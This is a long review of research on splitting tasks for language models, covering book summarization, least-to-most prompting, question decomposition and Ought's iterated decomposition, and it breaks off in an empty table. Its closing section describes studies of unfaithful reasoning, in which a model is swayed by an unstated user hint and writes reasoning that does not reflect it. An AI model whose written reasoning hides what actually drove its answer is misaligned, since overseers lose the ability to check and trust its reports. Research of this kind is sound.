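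The NoCha web page gives an example from the fantasy novel *The Tainted Cup*. The claims differ on whether a character can work out what type of portal a "reagents key" opens. She can't, because the key is really a cure for a poison. A call given only the scene with the key could miss this, just as the leaf call in *Pride and Prejudice* misreported a dance as a marriage.

Reading the whole book helped on this test. On the pairs that all the leading models attempted, GPT-4o got 58.2% right with the full text, 51.0% with the 50 excerpts that best matched the words of the claim, and 28.9% with five excerpts.

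Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *FABLES*, found a similar pattern when they had models check claims from summaries of seven novels. They used F1, which combines precision and recall in the same way as ROUGE-L, to score how well a model identified the false claims. GPT-4-Turbo scored 0.39 with the entire book and 0.25 with five retrieved passages. It scored only 0.26 with the quotations that human readers had cited as evidence, presumably because it also needed the story around them.

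Having the full text still helped with newer models and longer books. *SagaScale* (2026), a set of questions about novels that average over 250,000 tokens in English, compared supplying the full text with retrieval on 12 models. Supplying the full text could beat the other methods by a large margin, though most of the models still struggled at that length. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception. Letting a model run its own searches fixed much of what simple retrieval had missed. None of these tests used merged summaries, so they are stronger evidence that access to the original text helps than that merging summaries hurts.

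A model given the whole book in one call also often fails to combine information from different parts of it. The models in NoCha were right on 59.8% of the pairs that one or two sentences could settle, but on only 41.6% of those that required reasoning about the whole book. *NovelHopQA* (2025) found that accuracy fell as the text grew from 64,000 to 128,000 tokens and as the number of reasoning steps rose from one to four.

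In June 2024, GPT-4o had the best NoCha result, with 55.8% on all the pairs it attempted. By February 2025, OpenAI's o1-preview led with 67.4% (Pham, Chang and Iyyer, 2025, *CLIPPER*). Human readers who checked some of the claims agreed with 97.4% of the labels on single claims, which would come to about 95% for pairs if their mistakes were independent. Newer models have long since replaced o1-preview, so its gap with human readers in early 2025 is a poor guide to how well a current model reads a novel.

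Summaries usually left out material from the beginning or middle of a book. Claude 2, reading 88,000 tokens at a time, omitted the entire first generation from *A History of Burning*, a novel about several generations of an Indian family in Uganda. Kim and colleagues' readers complained that at least 20% of the summaries by Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's strongest model in early 2024, and 7.7% of those by GPT-4-Turbo put too much emphasis on the ending. Wu and colleagues' tree had tended to overemphasize the early parts of a book instead. A tree at least guarantees that the model writes about every chapter at some stage.

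Splitting a book can also help a model organize what it has read. Pham and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write true and false claims about novels, with explanations citing the relevant chapters. When the model worked directly from the whole text, 26.9% of 52 claims were free of errors, compared with 83.3% of 66 claims when it worked from a short summary of the book and outlines it had written one chapter at a time. Most of the improvement came from fewer wrong chapter citations, repeated claims and giveaway quotations. The share of invalid claims barely changed, from 11.5% to 9.1%.

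The outlines were about a tenth as long as the books. After training on claims made from the outlines, Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.0% on new claims of the same kind but only 32.2% on NoCha, which uses claims written by human readers. Pham and colleagues thought the difference arose largely because human readers write about details that the outlines often omit.

### Whether splitting makes summaries less truthful

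Kim and colleagues' main study is the largest human check of whether book summaries are truthful. They recruited 14 people who had already read some of 26 novels published in 2023 and 2024 to judge 3,158 claims from five models' summaries. Claude 3 Opus did best, with 91% of its claims faithful to the book. It took chunks of up to 180,000 tokens, so it usually read the whole novel in one call. GPT-3.5-Turbo, which took chunks of 2,048 tokens, scored 72%.

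Results from the two GPT-4 models suggest that larger chunks don't make summaries more faithful. GPT-4, which read 2,048 tokens at a time, was faithful in 78.2% of its claims, and GPT-4-Turbo, which read 100,000, was faithful in 77.6%. Readers complained about chronology in 46% of GPT-4's summaries and 36% of GPT-4-Turbo's, which fits the idea that reading more text at once helps with the order of events. But they complained about omissions in 65% of GPT-4's summaries and 81% of GPT-4-Turbo's. The models differed in more than chunk size, and each wrote only 26 summaries, so the study can't isolate the effect of splitting.

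Ou and Lapata ran the same model both ways, merging summaries of a book's parts and summarizing the book in one pass, but they checked the claims by hand for only one book, Lucy Score's *Things We Hide from the Light*. With Llama 3.1 70B, 59.1% of the claims in the merged summary were correct, compared with 60.0% in the one-pass summary. The merged summary contradicted the book more often, while the one-pass summary made more claims with no basis in the book. Across all 194 books, an automatic comparison with the source text gave the 70B model 57.8 for merging and 57.9 for one pass. The 8B model scored higher in one pass, 60.7 compared with 55.8 for merging.

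The missing experiment would use a current model on books that fit in its window, with readers checking merged and one-pass summaries of equal length. Cost has been an obstacle. Kim and colleagues paid readers $200 to check each book's set of summaries, even though the readers had already read the books in their own time. Automatic checking could not replace readers in 2024, when even Claude 3 Opus, given the whole book, scored only 0.58 at identifying false claims. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs*, a 2025 benchmark paper, describes an automated method that agreed with experts over 90% of the time at one twenty-fifth of the cost, which would make a larger comparison affordable.

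Ou and Lapata also gave the merging calls some of the original text, which Wu and colleagues had wanted to do but couldn't because GPT-3's window was too small. A separate program picked out important sentences from the book, and each merge received them along with the lower summaries. For the 70B model, this raised the fact-matching score from 42.2 to 45.6 and the share of correct claims in the hand-checked book from 59.1% to 72.7%. When the merges received only the sentences, the fact-matching score fell to 23.5. Summaries made from source text alone often dwelt on casual dialogue and scene descriptions, so the lower summaries were needed to cover the whole plot. The original sentences helped correct some of the errors in those summaries.

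## Least-to-most prompting

Splitting a problem into parts greatly improves accuracy on some short puzzles with strict rules, although in the cleanest comparison on novels, reading the whole book in one pass worked better than splitting it. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) raised a GPT-3 model's score on one set of artificial commands from 16.2% to 99.7% by having it split each command first.

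The lower score came from chain-of-thought prompting, in which the prompt shows a few worked examples and the model then writes out its own reasoning in one call before it answers. Zhou and colleagues, a team at Google, had found that this works well on problems about as hard as the examples but often fails on harder ones. Their alternative takes its name from a teaching technique and has two stages:

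1. One call lists the subproblems, from easy to hard. Its prompt contains a few problems that a person has already split.
2. Further calls solve the subproblems in that order. Each call receives some worked examples, the subproblems solved so far with their answers, and the next subproblem. The last item on the list is the original problem.

Least-to-most prompting needs no training. In the trees from earlier experiments, a leaf call got only a small piece of the input. Here, each call passes its answer to the later ones, so the last call sees the original problem and all the earlier answers. A high score therefore can't show that calls that each see only a fragment could do the task.

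Least-to-most prompting also fixes the list of subproblems before the model has solved any of them. *Reason from Future* (2025) criticizes this because the right subproblems may depend on what the model learns along the way. For instance, Christiano's question about whether the tariff made the Depression worse arose only once the dates were known, and least-to-most prompting has no way to add such a question partway through.

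### Joining last letters

In the simplest test, the model must join the last letters of the words in a list, so "think, machine, learning" should give "keg". The chain-of-thought prompt shows this example solved from scratch, by finding "k", "e" and "g" and then joining all three at once. The least-to-most prompt shows it solved by starting with "ke", the answer for "think, machine", then finding the "g" in "learning" and adding it to the end.

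Both prompts contained the same two lists, one of two words and one of three. In the least-to-most version, the first list works as a base case that shows how to start, and the second works as a recursive step that shows how to get from any answer to the next one. To handle 12 words, the model first writes out a series of progressively longer lists and then performs 11 joins.

Zhou and colleagues tested code-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3, on 500 random lists of each length. The last column of the table is an estimate that does not come from their paper.

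| Words in list | Chain-of-thought | Least-to-most | Least-to-most if each join is 97.3% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 84.2% | 94.0% | 92% |
| 6 | 69.2% | 88.4% | 87% |
| 8 | 50.2% | 83.0% | 83% |
| 10 | 39.8% | 76.4% | 78% |
| 12 | 31.8% | 74.0% | 74% |

The estimate uses the formula for error compounding, with one step per join. A score of 74.0% after 11 joins implies that each join is right with probability *p* = 0.74^(1/11), or about 97.3%. The same rate predicts the scores for 3, 5, 7 and 9 joins to within about two points. The model seems to have made independent errors at a nearly constant rate, regardless of the list's length.

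Chain-of-thought prompting doesn't fit a constant success rate per join. The same calculation gives 94.4% for 4 words but 90.1% for 12, so each letter became harder to place as the list grew. The long final join may be why. In all five failures printed in the paper, the model found every letter correctly but then joined them incorrectly, for example by turning "t", "e", "y", "s", "y", "s" into "teyssy". Least-to-most prompting replaces this long join with many short ones, but they still caused nearly all of its errors. In 19 of the 20 failures that the researchers examined at 12 words, the model had dropped or added a letter while joining.

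Prompt length doesn't explain the difference, because chain-of-thought prompting reached only 38.4% on 12 words even with eight examples and a prompt more than four times as long. But splitting the problem didn't make up for a model's poor performance on the individual steps. With four examples and an older version of the model, code-davinci-001, least-to-most prompting scored 19.6% on 4 words and 0.1% on 12.

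### Commands in an artificial language

SCAN, which Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published in 2018, is a set of over 20,000 commands in a small artificial language based on English. The learner must translate each command into a sequence of actions. "Run left and walk" becomes turn left, run, walk. "Look thrice after jump" becomes jump, look, look, look. "Around" means turning and acting four times, so "run around left twice" becomes 16 actions.

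The benchmark tests whether a learner that knows the parts of a language can understand new combinations of them. Researchers divide the commands into training and test sets in several ways. A random split is easy for ordinary neural networks, but the length split is much harder because every action sequence in the test set is longer than any in the training set.

Zhou and colleagues wrote eight examples of how to split a command. One of them splits "look around right thrice and walk" into "look right", "look around right", "look around right thrice" and "walk". Another 14 examples translated short commands into actions, and the team chose them to cover the meaning of everything that SCAN commands can contain. The chain-of-thought prompt had the same 14 translations but no examples of splitting. On the length split, the scores were:

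| Method | code-davinci-001 | text-davinci-002 | code-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer after examples | 0.4% | 6.0% | 16.7% |
| Chain-of-thought | 0.0% | 0.0% | 16.2% |
| Least-to-most | 60.7% | 76.0% | 99.7% |

This is strong evidence that splitting can help, since the chain-of-thought calls were given all the word meanings and the whole command and still nearly always failed. Earlier systems that specialized in SCAN had trained on more than 15,000 examples. The best model made 13 mistakes on the test set, none in splitting the command. Six times it misapplied "twice" or "thrice" after "around", once writing nine repetitions where the command called for twelve. Seven times it treated "after" as "and", which put the actions in the wrong order.

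SCAN is also close to the best case for decomposition. Its designers built long commands by combining short ones, and "run around left" means the same thing wherever it occurs, so splitting a command loses no dependencies between its parts. People had already worked out the grammar and put it into the prompt's eight examples. The model applied that grammar to longer commands very reliably, but it didn't have to discover how to split them.

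### Word problems

GSM8K is a collection of grade-school math word problems, where the way to split a problem is less obvious. Zhou and colleagues prompted the model with a single example, which asks how many apples Elsa and Anna have together if Elsa has 5 and Anna has 2 more than Elsa. The least-to-most prompt first lists two questions, how many apples Anna has and how many they have together, and then answers them. The chain-of-thought prompt gives the same solution without the list.

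For this test the model wrote both the list and the solution in one call, with a second call only to state the final answer. The two methods were therefore much more alike than on SCAN, and so were their scores:

| Steps in the expected solution | Chain-of-thought | Least-to-most |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76.68% | 74.53% |
| 3 | 67.29% | 68.91% |
| 4 | 59.39% | 59.73% |
| 5 or more | 39.07% | 45.23% |
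| All problems | 60.87% | 62.39% |

Listing the questions first did slightly worse on problems as short as the example and clearly better on the longest ones. Zhou and colleagues also tried fuller prompts, with separate calls for splitting and solving and several examples from GSM8K's training set. Least-to-most prompting then scored 68.01% and chain-of-thought prompting 68.61%. The better examples had raised both scores by more than splitting the problems ever did. Zhou and colleagues point out that most test problems needed no more steps than these examples, so the method rarely had to generalize to longer problems.

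The gains were larger on DROP, a set of questions about short passages. The team used only the questions with numerical answers. The score rose from 59.56% to 73.42% on passages about football, and from 74.77% to 82.45% on other passages. One question asks how many years passed between Catherine's marriage to a man named Killigrew and her death. With least-to-most prompting, the model found the years of the wedding (1566) and the death (1583), then subtracted to get 17. With chain-of-thought prompting, it used the date of Killigrew's later marriage to someone else.

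Zhou and colleagues thought the gain was probably larger because most DROP questions are trivial to split. Their check of 20 failures supports this. In 13, the model split the question acceptably but answered a subquestion wrongly, and in 3, the benchmark's own answer was wrong. Only 4 came from a bad split, such as one that just reworded the original question.

### Choosing the split

Decomposing the problems was the main obstacle on GSM8K. Zhou and colleagues found that the model could eventually solve almost every problem it had failed if a person wrote the decomposition. This didn't surprise them, because in their experience breaking a mathematics problem into parts one can solve is essentially solving it.

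The apple problem shows what they meant. Asking how many apples Anna has requires noticing that the total depends on her number, which is not given but can be worked out from the problem. If a person supplies that question, the person has done most of the reasoning, and the model only has to do two additions.

They also reported that prompts for splitting problems usually don't carry over from one subject to another. Examples of split mathematics problems are little help with a question like "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", where the useful subquestions are when Aristotle lived and when the laptop was invented. That kind of question needs new examples. Even within DROP, the team wrote one pair of prompts for football and another for everything else.

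This counts against the claim that a few generic moves are enough. The program that passes answers from call to call is the same for every task, but the model relied on examples that people rewrote for each task to split problems. It often failed to split a problem well even when given the whole problem, whereas Wei Dai's worry was about groups that see only fragments.

The result doesn't refute Christiano, however. Zhou and colleagues did not try breaking down the task of choosing how to split a problem, and their 2022 model may have been too weak to generalize from a few examples. The trouble with transfer also affects simpler methods. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, reviewed over 100 papers and tested 14 models on 20 datasets. They found that writing out the steps within one call helps mainly with mathematics and logic, and much less elsewhere.

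Hernández-Gutiérrez, Nikitin and colleagues (2025) later had more success with a single set of examples in *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning*. They prompted Meta's Llama 3 70B to split a problem, keep splitting the parts until it judged them simple enough to solve, and merge the answers. The examples came from arithmetic, coding, logic and other areas, but never from the task being tested. A call that split a subproblem received only that subproblem's description, so the parts were much more isolated than in least-to-most prompting.

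The researchers compared recursive splitting with chain-of-thought prompting that made several attempts and picked the most consistent answer, so that both methods used similar amounts of computation. Chain-of-thought prompting was better on short lists. Recursive splitting overtook it at a list length between 10 and 20 words on a version of the letter-joining task, and between 5 and 7 words on a task that replaces each word with its length and reverses the order. With examples from the letter-joining task itself, recursive splitting overtook least-to-most prompting only between 20 and 50 words.

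So the model could apply generic examples of splitting to tasks absent from its prompt, as the general claim requires. But both tasks involve lists, and splitting a list into shorter lists is obvious, so they provide little evidence about problems whose parts are hard to identify. The researchers expected trouble with some problems, especially in the natural sciences.

They also worked out when splitting can pay. Let *d* be the chance of a correct split, *m* the chance of a correct merge, and *u* the chance of solving the whole problem directly. If every part must be right, the chance that the tree succeeds is *d* × *m* multiplied by the chances of solving each part. None of those chances can exceed 1, so splitting can beat a direct attempt only if

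*d* × *m* > *u*.

If a model solves a problem directly 90% of the time, its splitting and merging must each be about 95% reliable for decomposition to have a chance of doing better. As models improve at solving whole problems, this condition gets harder to meet unless they also improve at splitting and merging. A model can sometimes get around this limit by correcting a wrong part during the merge, but in this experiment it did so by ignoring the parts and solving the problem directly, so the result can hardly be credited to decomposition.

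Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) report evidence in *Select-Then-Decompose* that seems to contradict the idea that splitting is the hard part. They tested Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters on competition mathematics problems, in all nine combinations of planner and solver. Using a larger model to solve the parts raised accuracy far more than using a larger one to split the problem. However, a strong solver may be able to work around a poor plan. Even the 14-billion-parameter model is also no substitute for a person who understands the problem, so the difference between model and human splits, which Zhou and colleagues tested, may be much larger than the difference between these models' splits.

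### Where the benchmarks stand

Splitting problems into subproblems can no longer raise GSM8K scores by much. Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 without built-in extended reasoning. Chain-of-thought prompting scored 93.45%, and three methods that used separate model calls scored between 90.79% and 92.47%.

Separate calls helped on other tasks. In one test, the model had to write a story that included the answers to five trivia questions. Chain-of-thought prompting scored 49.58%, and a plan with parallel subtasks scored 64.34%. The best method varied by task, and a step-by-step loop of planning and acting did best on code. Across the benchmarks, the parallel plan used about four times as many tokens as the single-call methods.

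SCAN has lasted longer as a test of what networks learn from training. *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025) reports 99.59% on the full benchmark for a specialized system trained on random artificial grammars. Ordinary transformers, the type of network behind language models, still failed on longer commands when the researchers trained them directly on SCAN. *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025) cautions that the near-perfect methods need extra training data or special designs that nobody has shown to work beyond such benchmarks. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026), reinforcement learning outperformed training by imitation, but accuracy generally still fell as the correct output grew beyond 26 actions. These findings don't contradict the 2022 result, because these models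 had to learn the rules from data, while Zhou and colleagues put the rules in the prompt.

### Models that split problems without a prompt

Reasoning models are language models that have learned to write a long chain of reasoning before answering. OpenAI released an early one, o1, in September 2024. According to *Towards Large Reasoning Models*, a 2025 survey, o1 systematically decomposes problems as they get harder. These models choose how to split each problem themselves, which brings them closer to the general claim. But they do the splitting within a single call that contains the whole problem, so their success is not evidence that a group of workers who each see only a fragment could do the same.

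Telling models with built-in reasoning to reason in steps adds little. *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 198 doctoral-level science questions, 25 times each. Adding "Think step by step" improved the average score of OpenAI's o3-mini by 2.9% and o4-mini by 3.1%, but lowered the score of Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 by 3.3%. Answers took 20% to 80% longer. Some older models without built-in reasoning gained over 10%, but the comparison was with a prompt telling them to answer immediately. The models were not told to list subproblems, so these results are only indirect evidence about least-to-most prompting.

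Forcing a split can make newer models worse. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Decomposition Tax*, compared a single call with a fixed series of four calls on 200 competition mathematics problems. When every call in the series could see the original problem, as the last call in least-to-most prompting can, the scores were still lower than for one call:

| Model | One call | Four calls, problem always visible | Four calls, only the previous output visible |
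|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-4-12B | 86.5% | 82.0% | 45.0% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 81.5% | 78.0% | 55.5% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 71.0% | 65.5% | 55.5% |

With only 200 problems, each gap between the first two columns could be due to chance, but all three are in the same direction. The single call to gpt-oss-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, also hit its length limit on 16 problems, so its score of 81.5% may be too low. Still, people chose the same four stages in advance for every problem, whereas least-to-most prompting makes a new list for each one, and stages suited to the problem might have worked better.

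Explicitly splitting a task can still help a reasoning model that plans badly. *D-CORE* (2026) describes a task that required several uses of software tools, on which Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model from Alibaba, wrote 1,616 tokens of reasoning. When the researchers prompted the model to divide the task into three subtasks and then fed it those subtasks by hand, one at a time, it used only 799 tokens in total, and the combined answers were correct. This was a single example, chosen as an illustration. The researchers also noted that prompting alone did not always work, and went on to train models to decompose tasks.

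## Answering questions by answering subquestions

In Christiano's example about the tariff and the Great Depression, a worker answers a hard question by asking easier ones and combining the replies. Several teams have had language models do the same with factual questions, which cover many more subjects than letter-joining or SCAN commands. Subquestions helped the models of 2020 to 2023 a lot. In a 2026 comparison, they barely helped the strongest models, which did slightly worse when each subquestion went to a separate call. Separate calls may still be useful because they make it easier to tell how a model reached its answer.

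### A model trained to split questions

A multi-hop question needs several facts, usually from different places, while a single-hop question needs only one. In *Unsupervised Question Decomposition for Question Answering*, Perez, Lewis and colleagues (2020) trained a model to split multi-hop questions into pairs of single-hop ones, without any human-written examples of such splits. They tested it on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each need facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs. The system gets each question along with ten paragraphs, eight of them irrelevant.

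The team first collected over 10 million simple questions, mostly from web pages. For each multi-hop question *q*, a program looked for two simple questions, *s*₁ and *s*₂, that resembled *q* but not each other. If *f* measures how similar two questions are, the program wanted the pair with the highest value of

*f*(*q*, *s*₁) + *f*(*q*, *s*₂) − *f*(*s*₁, *s*₂).

Without the last term, the two questions in a pair might have been the same question in slightly different words. The pairs were rough and often concerned the wrong people or places, so the team used a machine translation method that works without matched sentences, rather than training the splitter to copy them. The model turned a pair of simple questions into a multi-hop question and learned to recover the pair from it. It also learned to recover a multi-hop question from the pair it had produced.

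One of the team's examples is "Who is older, Annie Morton or Terry Richardson?"

1. The splitter produced "Who is Annie Morton?" and "When was Terry Richardson born?"
2. A second model, trained on single-hop questions, searched the paragraphs for each answer. It returned one sentence about Annie Morton, an American model born in October 1970, and another about Kenton Terry Richardson, an English footballer born in July 1999.
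3. A third model received the original question, the paragraphs, the subquestions and the two sentences. It answered "Annie Morton".

The answer follows from the two sentences, but it is probably wrong. Terry Richardson is also the name of a photographer born in 1965, and a question that mentions him alongside the fashion model Annie Morton most likely means the photographer. The second model looked up the birth date from a subquestion that didn't mention Morton, so nothing in the subquestion indicated which Terry Richardson was meant. Cross-chunk dependence can therefore cause errors even in an eight-word question.

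Splitting still raised the scores, which measure word overlap with the correct answer. The last column gives the scores when the program picked the simple questions at random and changed them only by swapping in names from the original question where it could.

| Version of HotpotQA | No subquestions | Trained splitter | Random subquestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 77.0 | 80.1 | 78.4 |
| Misleading extra paragraphs | 65.2 | 76.2 | 70.9 |
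| New set of irrelevant paragraphs | 67.1 | 77.1 | 70.7 |

Random subquestions produced between a third and a half of the gain, so much of the benefit didn't depend on splitting the question sensibly. The third model also did just as well on the original version when it received the retrieved sentences without the subquestions (80.2), but subquestions without answers didn't help (76.9). The subquestions worked mainly as search queries that led the second model to useful sentences. The third model, which also received the whole question and all the paragraphs, worked out the answer.

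The same question-splitting model helped with all four types of question in HotpotQA, where an earlier system needed a different model for each type. It could also split some questions about images and databases without further training, which is a small sign of generality.

### The compositionality gap

A model may know every fact that a question requires and still get the question wrong. Press and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring and narrowing the compositionality gap in language models*, introduced the term "compositionality gap" for the share of questions that a model gets wrong out of those for which it answers every subquestion correctly. Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023), in *Iterated Decomposition*, put Press and colleagues' figure at around 40%. Chain-of-thought prompting narrowed the gap. Press and colleagues' method, self-ask, narrowed it further by having the model write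 and answer follow-up questions before giving its final answer.

The gap is roughly what splitting can hope to recover. If a model lacks one of the facts, dividing the question won't supply it.

*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) measured the gap in newer models. In one task, the model gets the title *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas* and must give the year its author was born, which means getting from the book to John Boyne and from Boyne to 1971. Each prompt contained ten solved examples with no reasoning steps. Averaged over four tasks, the gap fell from 72% in the smallest Llama 3 model (1 billion parameters) to 39% in the largest (405 billion). Most of the improvement came at the smaller sizes, and the gap did not shrink between the 70-billion model and the version of the largest model trained to follow instructions.

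Built-in reasoning narrowed the gap more for OpenAI's models than for DeepSeek's. The gap was 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for the reasoning model o4-mini, while DeepSeek's reasoning model reduced it only from 41% to 31%. OpenAI doesn't publish how its models work, so Khandelwal and Pavlick could not determine what caused the difference.

They also looked inside a small Llama model for traces of the intermediate answer. When the model translated the opposite of a word into Spanish, the English opposite usually appeared partway through the computation. When it gave the birth year of a film's director, the director usually did not appear, even when the year was right. A model can therefore answer a two-step question in a single call without these methods detecting the intermediate answer.

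Some of the gap may come from unreliable recall. *Composition Collapse* (2026) points out that a model may recall a fact on one occasion and miss it on another, and that the usual measure counts this as a failure to combine facts. But some models recall facts reliably and still can't combine them. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026), a model trained on artificial biographies answered 97% of single-hop questions and almost no two-hop ones. Adding text that combined facts about some of the people helped it answer new questions about those people, but never about anyone else. One explanation from earlier studies, summarized in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), is that a network often retrieves the linking fact but its later layers fail to use it.

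For the general claim, this means that not every network that learns facts also learns to combine them. Writing down the intermediate answer, in the same call or between calls, is one way to supply that step from outside the network.

### A separate prompt for each kind of step

Self-ask uses one prompt to teach a model both to split a question and to answer the parts. *Decomposed Prompting* (Khot, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) gives each job its own prompt. One call, the decomposer, writes the next subtask and names a handler for it. An ordinary program, the controller, sends the subtask to that handler and adds the answer to the decomposer's input. These steps repeat until the decomposer signals that it has finished.

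To join the first letters of the words in "Jack Ryan", the decomposer calls one handler to list the words, a second to take the first letter of each, and a third to join them. A handler can be a model call with its own examples, a search engine or another decomposer. Unlike in least-to-most prompting, each new subtask can depend on the answers so far. For example, to find where the roller coaster Lost Gravity was made, the decomposer first generates a subquestion about its manufacturer. When the answer comes back as "Mack Rides", the decomposer generates a second subquestion about which country Mack Rides is from.

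The decomposer can also call itself. To reverse a list of words, it splits the list in half, reverses each half the same way, and joins the reversed halves in the opposite order. Once a list is down to about three words, a chain-of-thought prompt reverses it directly. With an older GPT-3 model, chain-of-thought prompting alone failed on lists longer than its examples, and the recursive version did much better. Writing the whole recursive procedure into a single prompt also failed, because the text became too long and convoluted. A newer GPT-3 model could reverse these lists without recursion.

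Khot and colleagues compared their method with least-to-most prompting on a harder version of the letter task, in which the model had to give, for example, the third letter of every word. Their method's accuracy stayed close to 100% as the lists grew from three to five words. Chain-of-thought and least-to-most prompting both did worse, even with prompts that spelled out the same steps. Using a separate prompt for the hard step, finding a letter by its position, seems to have worked better than including that step in one long prompt.

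The method also beat chain-of-thought prompting on questions about an invented world of films and awards. On three sets of real multi-hop questions, searching for each subquestion's answer generally beat searching with the full question, except on HotpotQA with the strongest model, where the two were about equal. *Question Decomposition for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) later found a similar limit. Splitting a question retrieves more of the relevant evidence, but it can add noise when the question is already precise.

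Khot and colleagues' largest gains on mathematics came mostly from extracting answers more reliably rather than from better reasoning. They used a second model call to read the final number from a finished chain of thought, which raised accuracy from 36% to 50.6% on GSM8K and from 78% to 95% on a simpler set of problems. The usual scoring program looks for the words "answer is" and misses solutions that end differently.

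As in least-to-most prompting, the program that passes answers along is generic, but people wrote the examples of how to split a task. They also chose the handlers for each task, though tasks can share handlers, such as the one that splits text.

### Finding the failing step and fixing it

Ought, the non-profit that had studied decomposition with human participants, treated a split as a program to debug. In *Iterated Decomposition*, Reppert and colleagues start with a simple split, run it on examples with known answers, and inspect the record of every call to find the failing step. They then change that step, perhaps by splitting it further, and run everything again.

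They applied this to questions about scientific papers. At first, a ranking model picked the most relevant paragraph of a paper, and GPT-3 answered from that paragraph alone. Five of the six tasks below concern randomized medical trials, and the last uses QASPER, a set of questions about papers on language processing. All scores are for papers or questions that were held back during development.

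| Task | Before | New paragraph selection only | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the trial use a placebo? | 71% | 65% | 98% |
| What was the placebo? | 25% | 10% | 65% |
| Which experiments does the paper report? | 40% | 55% | 70% |
| Which groups did each experiment compare? | 55% | 78% | 86% |
| How well did participants stick to the treatment? | 53% | 61% | 70% |
| QASPER | 38% | 55% | 69% |

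These are large improvements, but the starting point was weak. A call that receives only one paragraph can't return information from another, and all 51 incorrect "not mentioned" answers to the question about sticking to the treatment came from picking the wrong paragraph. The test sets were also small, with only 20 placebos to describe. Putting the paper into the prompt gave scores of 69% and 30% on the two placebo questions, though many full papers were too long for GPT-3's context window.

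For the placebo questions, the researchers wrote a decomposition based on how they read a trial themselves. It listed the groups of patients, then checked whether any group received something like a placebo and whether participants could have told which group they were in. The researchers also added a much simpler procedure that checked whether each paragraph pointed to a placebo and then combined the results. When they inspected the model calls, they found that the simple procedure accounted for almost all of the improvement in detecting placebos. This result favors generic moves, although a program that searched for words like "placebo" and "open-label" scored 94% on the same task. The keyword program described only 10% of the placebos correctly, so describing them did require a model that could read.

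The other tasks used two changes that weren't specific to any subject. The first was a new selection step, which had the model try to answer the question from each paragraph in turn and measured how likely it was to reply that the paragraph didn't contain the answer. The step kept every paragraph for which that reply was unlikely. The second change added solved examples to the answering prompt to show the model how much detail to give. Without them, the model might report that patients' compliance was "good" and leave out the figures.

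Both changes helped again on QASPER. The team moved the procedure from medicine to computer science without redesigning the split, but replaced the solved examples with ones from QASPER. These examples account for 14 of the 31 points gained. Wu and colleagues had seen something similar when they gave each summarizing call the question its summary had to answer.

People also chose which steps to use. They tried several other generic steps, including one that removed redundant paragraphs and one that added missing context to each paragraph, and both lowered the treatment adherence score from 61% to 54%. Someone with access to the right answers had to find out which plausible steps worked. Reppert and colleagues expected language models to take over this job eventually.

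### Whether the written reasoning is the real reasoning

Ought wanted to split tasks partly so that people could check the steps, but checking them is only useful if the model relies on them. A model can settle on an answer for one reason and write down another. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, tested whether subquestions help with this. The team, almost all at Anthropic, used a model related to Claude 1.3 and compared chain-of-thought prompting with two ways of using subquestions:

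- In chain-of-thought decomposition, the model writes subquestions and answers them, all in one call.
- In factored decomposition, the model writes the subquestions, separate calls answer them, and a final call answers the original question with those answers in its prompt.

For example, to decide whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore, the model asks when each band formed, gets 1996 and 2004, and answers yes. In factored decomposition, the prompt that asks when Paramore formed doesn't mention The Shins. Only the calls that answer subquestions are isolated in this way, because the calls that write the subquestions and give the final answer include the whole question.

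The researchers used 300 multiple-choice questions from each of four datasets. Questions in HotpotQA and StrategyQA take several steps to answer, those in OpenBookQA cover elementary science, and those in TruthfulQA concern common misconceptions. The first column gives the model's accuracy when it saw solved examples and answered without reasoning.

| Questions | No reasoning | Chain of thought | Subquestions, one call | Subquestions, separate calls |
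|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 77.0% | 87.3% | 86.7% | 83.0% |
| StrategyQA | 79.0% | 87.0% | 88.0% | 83.0% |
| OpenBookQA | 88.0% | 91.0% | 90.3% | 85.7% |
| TruthfulQA | 74.7% | 78.7% | 77.3% | 75.3% |
| Average | 79.7% | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |

Writing the reasoning as subquestions barely lowered accuracy. Moving the subquestions into separate calls lowered it by 3.8 points, or about 46 of the 1,200 questions, leaving only a third of chain-of-thought prompting's gain over no reasoning. On the science questions, separate calls did worse than no reasoning.

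One cause was that the model sometimes wrote subquestions that made no sense on their own. When such a question went unanswered, the model might ask it again in the same form. The researchers had added examples to the prompt to prevent this, but the problem continued. Sometimes the answers also supported more than one of the choices, and the model picked one in the final call without explaining why.

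Radhakrishnan and colleagues call reasoning faithful to the extent that it reflects the model's actual reasoning. Nobody can observe that directly, so they used four indirect tests:

- They cut the reasoning short after each step, starting with none of it, and checked how often the model still gave its original answer. A higher score means that the answer depended on more of the reasoning.
- They put a mistake into one step, had the model rewrite the steps after it, and counted how often the final answer changed.
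- They added a remark in which the user suggests a wrong answer, and measured the fall in accuracy. The model never mentioned the remark in its reasoning, so any fall means that something unstated affected the answer.
- They made "A" the right choice in every solved example, and measured accuracy on questions where "A" was wrong.

| Test | Chain of thought | Subquestions, one call | Subquestions, separate calls |
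|---|---|---|---|
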